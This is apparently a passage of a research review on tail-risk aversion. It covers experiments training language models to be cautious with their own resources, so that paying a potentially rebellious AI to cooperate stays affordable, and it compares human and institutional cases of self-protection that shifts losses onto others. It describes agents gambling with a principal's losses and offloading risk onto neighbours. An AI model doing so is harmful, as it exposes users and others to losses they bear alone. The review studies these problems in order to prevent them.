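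None of the GPT figures indicates a strong aversion to tail risk. An agent that minimised its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes would prefer any sure amount to this gamble, because those outcomes all pay nothing. GPT-4.1's answer matches that of an agent that averages over the worst 80% of outcomes, and GPT-5.6's matches that of an agent that averages over about the worst 95%.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that bets at even odds cannot show how a model treats a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Changing who receives the prize can show whether a model is more careful with a user's money than with its own, but each bet affects only one party, so the model cannot lower its own risk by raising someone else's.

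If the trend toward risk neutrality holds at higher stakes, A would no longer have a reason to buy the shield, but a misaligned AI would be far more expensive to pay off.

### Training models to protect their own resources

Forethought's proposal to pay AI systems to cooperate requires models that are cautious about their own resources even when they could gain almost anything by rebelling. But developers can afford to train them only on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution learned at low stakes persists at very high ones.

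Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on gambles with prizes of up to $100 to follow CARA with α = 0.01, the strength Forethought recommends. It was then tested on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test, a "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and a riskier option offered a lower chance of a vast one.

The untrained model cooperated about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, whether or not the training data included questions with several equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 52%, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, gave 39%. Four other models showed similar effects.

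A rate of 70% is much too low for a safeguard. If a model faced ten such choices and had an independent 30% chance of failing each one, it would have a 97% chance of choosing the risky option at least once. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the learned caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired character in a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also specified CARA with α = 0.01. They put it in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher, and trained another copy to answer as the teacher would without having the constitution in its own prompt. The training used 960 ordinary decisions about subjects such as careers, farming and research budgets, and did not include the menus of gambles used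 in the test.

The best of twelve versions of the constitution for each model raised the rate of cooperative choices from 14% to 91% in Google's Gemma-4-31B and from 10% to 86% in Gemma-4-12B. Two Qwen models improved much less, from 44% to 54% and from 19% to 39%. The table shows results for the Gemma models alongside those of tie training, Zhang and colleagues' method that includes equally good options. Each figure in the table is the share of answers that match the target level of caution.

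| What is at stake | Gemma-4-12B: untrained | Character training | Tie training | Gemma-4-31B: untrained | Character training | Tie training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own money | 10% | 86% | 59% | 14% | 91% | 89% |
| The agent's computing time | 19% | 75% | 83% | 23% | 81% | 54% |
| A user's money | 23% | 57% | 78% | 21% | 26% | 81% |
| Lives saved | 16% | 32% | 51% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
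| The agent's own money, when excessive caution is the mistake | 79% | 76% | 98% | 82% | 62% | 99% |

After character training, Gemma-4-31B became more cautious with its own money and computing time, but it took risks with other people's lives exactly as often as before. Its choices about a user's money hardly changed.

This is partly what Dhoot and colleagues asked for. According to one statement in the constitution, the agent should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow a user's preferences about the user's money. Tie training has no such statement, and its effects carried over much better to a user's money, although the two methods differ in other ways too. The constitution deliberately describes an agent that is averse to its own losses and leaves the treatment of other people's losses to the rest of the agent's training.

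More CARA-style caution about lives would not necessarily be an improvement. With α = 0.01 per life, an agent would rather save 500 people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving a million, because its utility nearly reaches its maximum after the first few hundred lives. The low scores for lives saved show that a developer cannot assume that caution about one kind of loss will produce sensible choices about another, but given choices like this one, they don't show that the model became worse at protecting people.

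The last row of the table is relevant to Forethought's problem of theft by overly risk-averse AIs. In the test set, the options that researchers label "steal" represent excessive caution, but they are ordinary gambles and do not mention theft. Gemma-4-31B chose them 18% of the time before character training and 38.5% afterwards. When it had to divide a budget between a safe option and a favourable gamble, it typically put nothing into the gamble. Training had made the model cautious but had not taught it the intended degree of caution.

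Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer smaller rewards now to larger rewards later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate of these short-sighted answers rose from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B, from 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B, from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B. When Dhoot and colleagues trained the Qwen models on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, the rate rose about half as much. That character had no such effect on Gemma-4-31B, so the risk-averse constitution is the more likely cause of that model's increase.

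An AI's short-sightedness could weaken the plan to reward honest work with a bonus years later. If the AI discounted future income at 30% a year instead of 10%, a developer paying it after five years would have to promise about $1,460 rather than about $633. However, the test questions did not measure discount rates, so they give no estimate of the real cost.

### Agents that can run out of resources

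An agent's willingness to take risks also depends on how much it has left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect with a mathematical model, using an AI assistant as the running example.

The agent has a budget b and adds each reward R to it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It therefore cannot lose more than b, and counts a reward as

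max(−b, R).

The agent maximises the expected total of these rewards over a fixed number of steps. It has no built-in preference for risk or safety, but its limited budget gives it reasons for both. It can ignore any part of a loss beyond b, which encourages gambling, but it has to survive to collect later rewards, which encourages caution. With a large enough budget, both effects disappear and the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward.

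In the example, the budget is a user's remaining patience, and the assistant can give three kinds of answer. The table assumes a budget of 10 and one answer left.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Real average | Average the agent counts | User's CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 45 |

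The agent gives the very detailed answer because it would bear only 10 of the possible loss of 100. A principal (the person the agent acts for) who bore the full loss would prefer the moderate answer. With one step left, the agent chooses the very detailed answer at any budget below 50.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a general condition for such gambling. Let G(a) be the average reward from action a when every negative result counts as zero, and let a⁺ be the action with the highest G. When its budget is small enough, the agent chooses a⁺ over another action a if

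G(a⁺) − G(a) ≥ V_max · P(a turns out well) − V_min · P(a⁺ turns out well) + b.

V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values the agent's future could have. On the last step, both are zero, so the gap in G only has to be at least b. The agent's choice then differs from the principal's whenever the principal must bear the whole loss and would prefer a different action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the gap between the very detailed and moderate answers is 0.5, so the condition guarantees the gamble only for budgets up to 0.5, a hundredth of the range in which the agent actually gambles.

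Making the agent averse to its own tail risk would help here only if it had a harmless option. At the 10% level, its own CVaR is −1 if it asks for more detail, 0 if it gives the very detailed answer and 10 if it gives the moderate one, so it would ask. If it could not ask, it would give the very detailed answer, even though that answer more than doubles the user's CVaR compared with the moderate one.

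A larger penalty for the bad result would change nothing, so the principal has to make another action more attractive. In this example, raising the reward for a neutral result from 1 to anything above 9 would lead the agent to ask for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a principal can always steer the agent away from a particular bad result in this way if two of the agent's actions have no possible results in common. Without such a pair, they cannot guarantee that any set of rewards will work.

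An agent that plans only a few steps ahead has little future income to protect, so it gambles when its budget is low. With a long enough horizon, it protects what it has left. In the example, an agent with a low budget stops giving the very detailed answer once it plans somewhere between 100 and 200 steps ahead. The agent is assumed to know every probability and plan perfectly, and real language models do neither. But if a similar effect exists in them, the short-sightedness that came with character training could make a cautious model bolder when it is about to run out of resources.

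## Evidence from people and institutions: laboratory games, banks, roads and rivers

People and firms often face choices like A's. A household can put a wall around its own garden or help to pay for a flood barrier, and a driver can buy a heavier car. Researchers can measure how such choices affect other people, sometimes with millions of observations. Motives are harder to measure, because someone who buys a heavy car may be afraid of crashes or may need to tow a boat, whereas a designer knows what an artificial agent minimises.

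### Private and shared defences

Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, put 200 people into groups of four and gave each group a common threat. Members had an average of 90 units each in every round, and anyone who ended the round unprotected lost all the units they had kept. A common pool of 180 units protected the whole group. In most rounds, members could also buy protection for themselves alone for 45, 55, 65 or 75 units.

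When private protection was unavailable, 78% of groups built the shared defence. When it was available for 45 units, no group with equal resources built the shared defence, and 93% of the members of those groups protected themselves. This apparent collapse of cooperation did little damage, because four private defences at 45 units cost the same as one shared defence.

The harm was clearer in groups where two members had 120 units each and the other two had 60. At a price of 65 or 75, the poorer members could not afford private protection, and their combined 120 units were not enough to build the shared defence. If both richer members protected themselves, the poorer ones had no way to avoid the loss. Poorer members put more of their resources into the common pool than anyone else, yet they were the most likely to be left unprotected. Richer members also withdrew support when the poorer ones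 gave less, and at these prices the poorer members responded by giving more.

An own-tail agent would buy private protection in this game, but so would a selfish, risk-neutral player who did not trust the others. Gross and colleagues found that the richer members' choices depended largely on how much they valued other people's welfare, which the researchers measured in a separate task. They also measured attitudes to risk, but they report no result for this in the main paper. The experiment therefore shows that private protection can leave others exposed, but not that risk aversion leads people to choose it.

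Another 61 people made the same decisions on behalf of a group, with no stake of their own. They chose the shared defence more often than the groups did and divided its cost in a way that reduced inequality. When the researchers offered to hand the decision to such an outsider, 51% of the poorer members voted in favour, compared with 37% of the richer members, who were better able to protect themselves.

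An earlier experiment measured how much people will pay to avoid depending on a group. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave each of four players 100 points over ten rounds. The shared defence cost 160 points, or 40 each, and private protection cost between 40 and 80. On average, groups switched to the shared defence only when private protection cost more than 1.7 times an equal share. (The paper describes this as a saving of more than 70%, but 40 points is about 41% less than 68.)

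This premium is consistent with very different attitudes to risk. At the switching point, a player can keep 32 points for certain or 60 points if the shared defence succeeds. A risk-neutral player would be indifferent if they thought success was 53% likely, while a player who minimised CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes would be indifferent at about 95%. Risk-neutral players with little trust and very cautious players with a lot of trust would therefore make the same choice. Gross and De Dreu say they cannot separate fear of exploitation, fear of failure and a simple wish to be independent.

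When players could also punish each other, giving up one point for every three they took from the target, groups built the shared defence more often but ended up poorer. People who gave generously to the shared defence mostly punished those who protected themselves, and those players punished them back.

### Risk-averse players in a climate game

Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette (2024), in *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game*, tested whether cautious people protect themselves or their group. They had 192 students play ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, a disaster could cost every member 200, and each member divided 25 tokens between two defences. Each token spent on mitigation lowered the probability of the disaster for everyone by two thirds of a percentage point, while each token spent on adaptation reduced only that player's loss, by 1.3%.

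In the first version of the game, the probability of a disaster was 83.3% if nobody paid for mitigation.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four mitigate | 16.7% | 200 each | 33 each | 200 each |
| All four adapt | 83.3% | 135 each | 112 each | 135 each |
| One adapts | 33.3% | 135 | 45 | 135 |
| The other three mitigate | 33.3% | 200 each | 67 each | 200 each |

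The last two rows describe the same group. If the others mitigate, a risk-neutral player should too, because this lowers its expected loss from 45 to 33. A player that minimises its own CVaR at the 10% level should adapt whatever the others do. The chance of disaster never falls below 16.7%, so its worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of disasters, and only adaptation reduces the loss from a disaster. By adapting, it doubles the other three players' expected losses.

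A joint-tail objective at the same level would not help. The joint CVaR is 800 if everyone mitigates and 540 if everyone adapts, so a planner who minimised it would choose adaptation and more than triple the group's expected loss. The planner would prefer mitigation only at tail levels above about 25%. Making a disaster less likely does not lower CVaR as long as the disaster still fills the whole tail. A designer therefore has to consider the hazard's probability when choosing the tail level, as well as deciding whose losses to count.

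The students were much less cautious than that, spending an average of 17.3 of their 25 tokens on mitigation. When they knew the probabilities, those who were risk-averse in a separate lottery task spent less on mitigation than risk-neutral players, and so spent more on themselves. This is the most direct evidence here that people who are averse to their own risk leave others more exposed.

The result comes from one part of one experiment, with 64 students. In a second version, where players did not know the initial probability, those who disliked unknown probabilities gave less to mitigation. In a third, players could pay to learn the probability, and neither attitude had a detectable effect on how they divided their tokens. Players who disliked unknown probabilities also gave less in the first version, where the only unknown was what the other players would do. Van Driessche and colleagues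 suggest that this uncertainty about the other players may explain the lower giving. If so, the behaviour is a human counterpart of the stag hunt, where strategic risk aversion leads agents to stop relying on a partner.

Other studies make it harder to draw a general rule. In *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (Hasson, Löfgren and Visser, 2009), people played only once and had to put everything into either mitigation or adaptation. Only about a quarter chose mitigation, and changing the size of the possible loss had no clear effect. Van Driessche and colleagues also cite a survey of forestry professionals in which the risk-averse were less likely to adapt to climate change. These respondents may have seen adaptation itself as risky, whereas in the laboratory game it always worked.

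In all of these games, private protection used up resources that would otherwise have protected the group. That is a weaker kind of harm than pushing a loss onto someone else, as A's shield did. Some people who would refuse to help with a shared defence might still be unwilling to flood a neighbour.

### Deciding for other people

Other experiments compare the risks people take for themselves with the risks they take for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 such studies covering 7,576 participants. They expressed the difference in units of standard deviation, with positive numbers meaning that people took more risk for others.

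| Type of decision | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Financial | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Medical | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Described only as losses | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |

On average, people were no more careful with other people's outcomes than with their own. They took fewer risks for others in medical decisions and more in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out. Batteux and colleagues suggest that social norms could explain the difference, because people may see caution as responsible in medicine and boldness as admirable in romance. Nearly all the financial studies involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat a loss that could ruin someone.

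Accountability may also affect how much risk people take for others. In one investment experiment that Batteux and colleagues describe, people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable. Another study found that doctors chose more cautiously for patients partly because they feared legal consequences. Too few studies varied accountability for Batteux and colleagues to estimate its overall effect.

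Professionals do not seem very different from other people when they take risks for someone else. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 people, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Participants made decisions about pensions, layoffs and salary negotiations, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between decisions made for oneself and those made for others. Each experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations. Some earlier studies of similar decisions reported differences of about 0.7. These results make a difference that large unlikely, but the experiments could easily have missed one of 0.1.

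These studies are evidence about whether people have something like a third-party-tail objective, and they suggest that most people do not apply a special level of caution when choosing for others. They compare choices people made for themselves with choices they made for others, so they do not test externalisation, where people make themselves safer by putting someone else at risk.

### German banks with the same borrowers

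In theory, banks can become more likely to fail together when each diversifies to protect itself. Evidence from Germany shows a related pattern, but the researchers who found it favour an explanation involving limited liability, the rule that a firm's owners can lose no more than they have invested.

Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2021), in *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks*, studied about 170 German commercial banks from 2006 to 2014. A national credit register recorded their loans to each other and their larger loans to firms. A bank that wants to spread its risks should lend to banks whose borrowers are different from its own. Elliott and colleagues found the opposite. When they compared a pair of banks at the 75th percentile of similarity with a pair at the 25th, the more similar pair lent each other about 31% more, or €13.8 million. (A later section of the paper gives 26%.)

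An example shows why owners might want this. Suppose two banks lend to each other. Each bank's borrowers default 10% of the time, which costs the bank 80. A bank also loses 20 if the other fails. Each bank's owners can lose at most 30, and its creditors bear the rest. The two banks' borrowers either default independently or are the same firms.

| For each bank | Different borrowers | Same borrowers |
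|---|---|---|
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 10% |
| Owners' expected loss | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Creditors' expected loss | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Owners' CVaR, worst 20% | 24 | 15 |
| CVaR of owners' and creditors' combined loss, worst 10% | 82 | 100 |

When a bank and its partner lend to different borrowers, the bank sometimes survives while its partner fails, and the bank's owners then lose 20. When both lend to the same borrowers, the partner fails only when the bank has failed too and its owners have nothing left to lose. Sharing borrowers therefore lowers the owners' expected loss by 1.8 and raises the creditors' by the same amount. Elliott and colleagues call this systemic risk shifting.

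In this example, risk-neutral owners prefer to share borrowers, and so do owners who minimise CVaR over their worst 20% of outcomes. Owners who minimise it over their worst 10% have no preference, because CVaR is 30 either way. The owners' attitude to risk therefore matters much less than the limit on what they can lose. If they had to cover every loss, tail-averse owners would choose different borrowers (a CVaR of 82 against 100), risk-neutral owners would have no preference, and only risk-seeking owners would still choose to share.

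The German data fit both limited liability and risk-seeking, but not a simple story in which banks fully liable for their losses try to reduce their own tail risk. The data don't show that owners deliberately chose to fail together, because Elliott and colleagues observed loans, not motives, and claim only a correlation.

Much of that correlation comes from lasting features of particular pairs of banks. Once Elliott and colleagues control for these, the estimated difference in lending falls from about 31% to about 14% and is only weakly significant. With the same controls, similarity does not predict which banks start lending to each other. Two banks that specialise in the same industry may lend to each other simply because they understand each other's business. Elliott and colleagues also mention a later model by Jackson and Pernoud, in which banks want to fail together even without limited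 liability. Each bank wants to be solvent when its partners are doing well, because its claims on them are worth most then.

Some protection failed for this reason in the 2008 financial crisis. Elliott and colleagues describe investment banks that bought insurance against losses on risky mortgages from specialised insurers. Some of those insurers had invested in the same kind of mortgages, so when the banks needed the insurance, the insurers were less able to pay.

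However, Elliott and colleagues prove that if banks maximise their total value, including the part owed to creditors, and shocks are rare enough, no bank gains by leaving the arrangement that is best for society. A bank that causes new failures loses money on its own claims as the damage spreads through the network, and this loss is enough to deter it as long as its owners cannot pass the loss on to creditors.

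### System-wide measures in bank regulation

Regulators could use CoVaR or marginal expected shortfall (MES) to find banks whose losses coincide with everyone else's. Both measures had some success in tests that their inventors ran after the 2007–2009 crisis. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues found that firms with a high MES before the crisis tended to lose more of their market value during it, and that adding a measure of debt improved the prediction. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a forecast using data from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the variation in ΔCoVaR during the crisis. The second result is less useful than it sounds, because the forecast was of ΔCoVaR itself and not of losses to banks or taxpayers.

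Both measures normally rely on share prices. Elliott and colleagues could not use CoVaR for their whole sample because only some German commercial banks have publicly traded shares. They cite other research that found market-based measures to be a good proxy for the overlap in banks' loans, so the measures may work well where share prices exist. A regulator with access to a credit register can measure the overlap directly.

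The international surcharge on the largest banks uses neither measure. The Basel Committee scores each bank on its size, its links to other financial firms, its complexity, its business abroad and how hard it would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The scores estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do but not how likely it is to fail at the same time as others.

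The surcharge's effect on losses is hard to isolate because it arrived alongside higher general capital requirements, new liquidity rules and regular stress tests. The bank failures of March 2023 provide mixed evidence. Credit Suisse, which was on the list and subject to the lowest surcharge, still needed a rescue. US authorities declared the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list, a systemic risk so that they could protect all its depositors.

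The two-bank example also suggests that a modest capital increase makes failure less costly for creditors without giving banks any reason to fail at different times. If a surcharge raised the owners' stake from 30 to 40, creditors would lose 10 less whenever a bank failed, but the owners would still gain 1.8 by sharing borrowers. This gain would start to shrink only when their stake exceeded 80. A charge that depended on the overlap between banks' loans would directly address the incentive to share borrowers.

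### Heavier cars

A heavier car protects the people inside it and endangers those it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%, after controlling for the weight of the vehicle that was hit. They obtained similar results using three statistical methods.

The data covered 4.8 million police-reported collisions in eight US states. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, puts the probability of a death at 0.19% per collision. The 47% increase estimated in that version adds about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra death in every 1,100 collisions. The estimate applies once a collision has happened, so it does not show whether heavier vehicles crash more or less often.

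The Journalist's Resource describes the result as an "arms race", because each driver has a reason to buy a heavier car than everyone else's. Whether this race makes everyone less safe depends on how much protection the extra weight gives. Suppose every car becomes 1,000 pounds heavier. In a two-car collision, the other car's extra weight raises each person's risk of death by 47%, while their own car's extra weight lowers it. If the two effects multiply, everyone's risk rises overall unless the extra weight of their own car cuts it by at least 32%.

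Aversion to tail risk could intensify this race. Suppose a buyer treats death as a very large loss and minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. Because the chance of death is far below 10%, this buyer gives it ten times the weight that a risk-neutral buyer would, but gives the car's price the same weight. The cautious buyer would therefore pay up to ten times as much for the same improvement in safety. However, Anderson and Auffhammer measured the effect of vehicle weight, not buyers' attitudes to risk. People also buy large vehicles for space, comfort or work, and those vehicles endanger others just as much.

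Drivers pay for very little of this danger. A driver who causes a crash may have to pay damages, but one who is not at fault usually pays nothing, even if the weight of the car turned an injury into a death. Anderson and Auffhammer estimate the total cost to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon. Such a tax would be an imprecise way to discourage heavy cars because it charges for fuel rather than weight. The owner of an electric car would pay none of it, even though the battery can make the car very heavy.

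### Levees

A levee, or embankment, keeps a river off land that would otherwise hold some of the floodwater for a while, so it can raise the water level on the opposite bank, upstream or farther down. A levee can therefore work much like A's shield, whereas a wall around a single house hardly changes the river. Gross and colleagues illustrate their game with a village that can build one dam for everyone or a dam around each house, but the game has no equivalent of water pushed toward the neighbours.

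Suppose towns A and B face each other across a river, and C lies downstream. A flood brings 100 units more water than the river can carry between the levees, and each unit does damage of 1. If the levees are equally high, A and B take 50 each. Either town can raise its levee at a cost of 5.

| | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither town raises its levee | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
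| Only A raises its levee | 5 | 100 | 0 | 105 |
| Both raise their levees | 5 | 5 | 100 | 110 |

The numbers are invented, and a real river would need a hydraulic model, but the order of events is realistic. A's wall gives B a strong reason to build one too, and once both have built, all the water goes to C. An agreement between A and B to minimise their joint losses would make matters worse for C, because together they do best if both build. Only a decision-maker that also counted C's losses would leave the levees as they are.

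Governments sometimes make the opposite choice and flood some land on purpose. In May 2011, the US Army Corps of Engineers blew open a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, to lower the Mississippi and protect Cairo, Illinois, and other places. The water covered about 130,000 acres of farmland. The government had bought the right to flood most of this land decades earlier, so the landowners or their predecessors had already received some payment. The Corps still moved a loss from one group to another, but its planners had considered the losses of both groups.

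### How much of the loss came back

The returning share differs less between these cases than the cases themselves do.

| Act | Who bears the added loss | Share that returns to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Buying private protection in Gross and colleagues' game | Group members who cannot afford it | None, once the buyer is protected |
| Moving all 25 tokens to adaptation in Van Driessche and colleagues' game | The other three players | 18%, if they all mitigate |
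| Sharing borrowers with a partner bank, in the example | The banks' creditors | None |
| Driving a heavier car | People in other vehicles | Little, unless taxes or insurance depend on weight |
| Raising a levee | People across the river or downstream | None, unless the builder pays compensation |

The climate game is the only case in which a substantial share of the harm returns to the player that causes it. A player that switches from mitigation to adaptation makes a disaster more likely for all four players, which adds 100 to the others' expected losses and 22.5 to its own. The player's own share is 18% of the total, which is enough to keep a risk-neutral player from switching. It has no effect on a player that minimises CVaR at the 10% level. The disaster already accounts for all of the worst 10% of that player's outcomes, so making it more likely does not raise the player's CVaR.

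A designer who relies on liability would therefore have to increase the actor's loss in a disaster, for example by fining players who had not mitigated. A fine of more than 65 in each disaster would outweigh the protection from adaptation.

### What artificial agents would have in common with people

Prices, budgets and returning shares are features of the situation, so they should affect an artificial agent much as they affect a person. If private protection is cheap and only some agents can afford it, those agents have a reason to leave the others exposed. The bank example also applies, although software has no shareholders. If an agent's episode ends when it fails, it ignores anything that happens afterwards. It therefore loses less if its partners fail when it does than if they fail while it is still running, so it may learn to depend on the same power supply or data source as they do.

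The human results are a poor guide to how often artificial agents would protect themselves. In Gross and colleagues' experiment, 26% of unequal groups still built the shared defence when private protection was cheapest, partly because some richer members cared about others. An agent with a purely own-tail objective has no concern for others. Neighbours, courts and elections may also restrain drivers and town councils in ways the studies did not measure. However, a designer can forbid an agent to use a shield at all, which is much harder to do with a population of drivers.

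Artificial agents could also help separate motives that are mixed together in people. Van Driessche and colleagues' game has simple rules and known probabilities, so researchers could give it to learning agents with different tail levels. If the other three players mitigate, an agent that minimises its own CVaR should spend everything on adaptation at any level below about 25%, and everything on mitigation above that. These agents would have no fear, generosity or desire for independence, so a switch near 25% would be strong evidence that the objective caused it.
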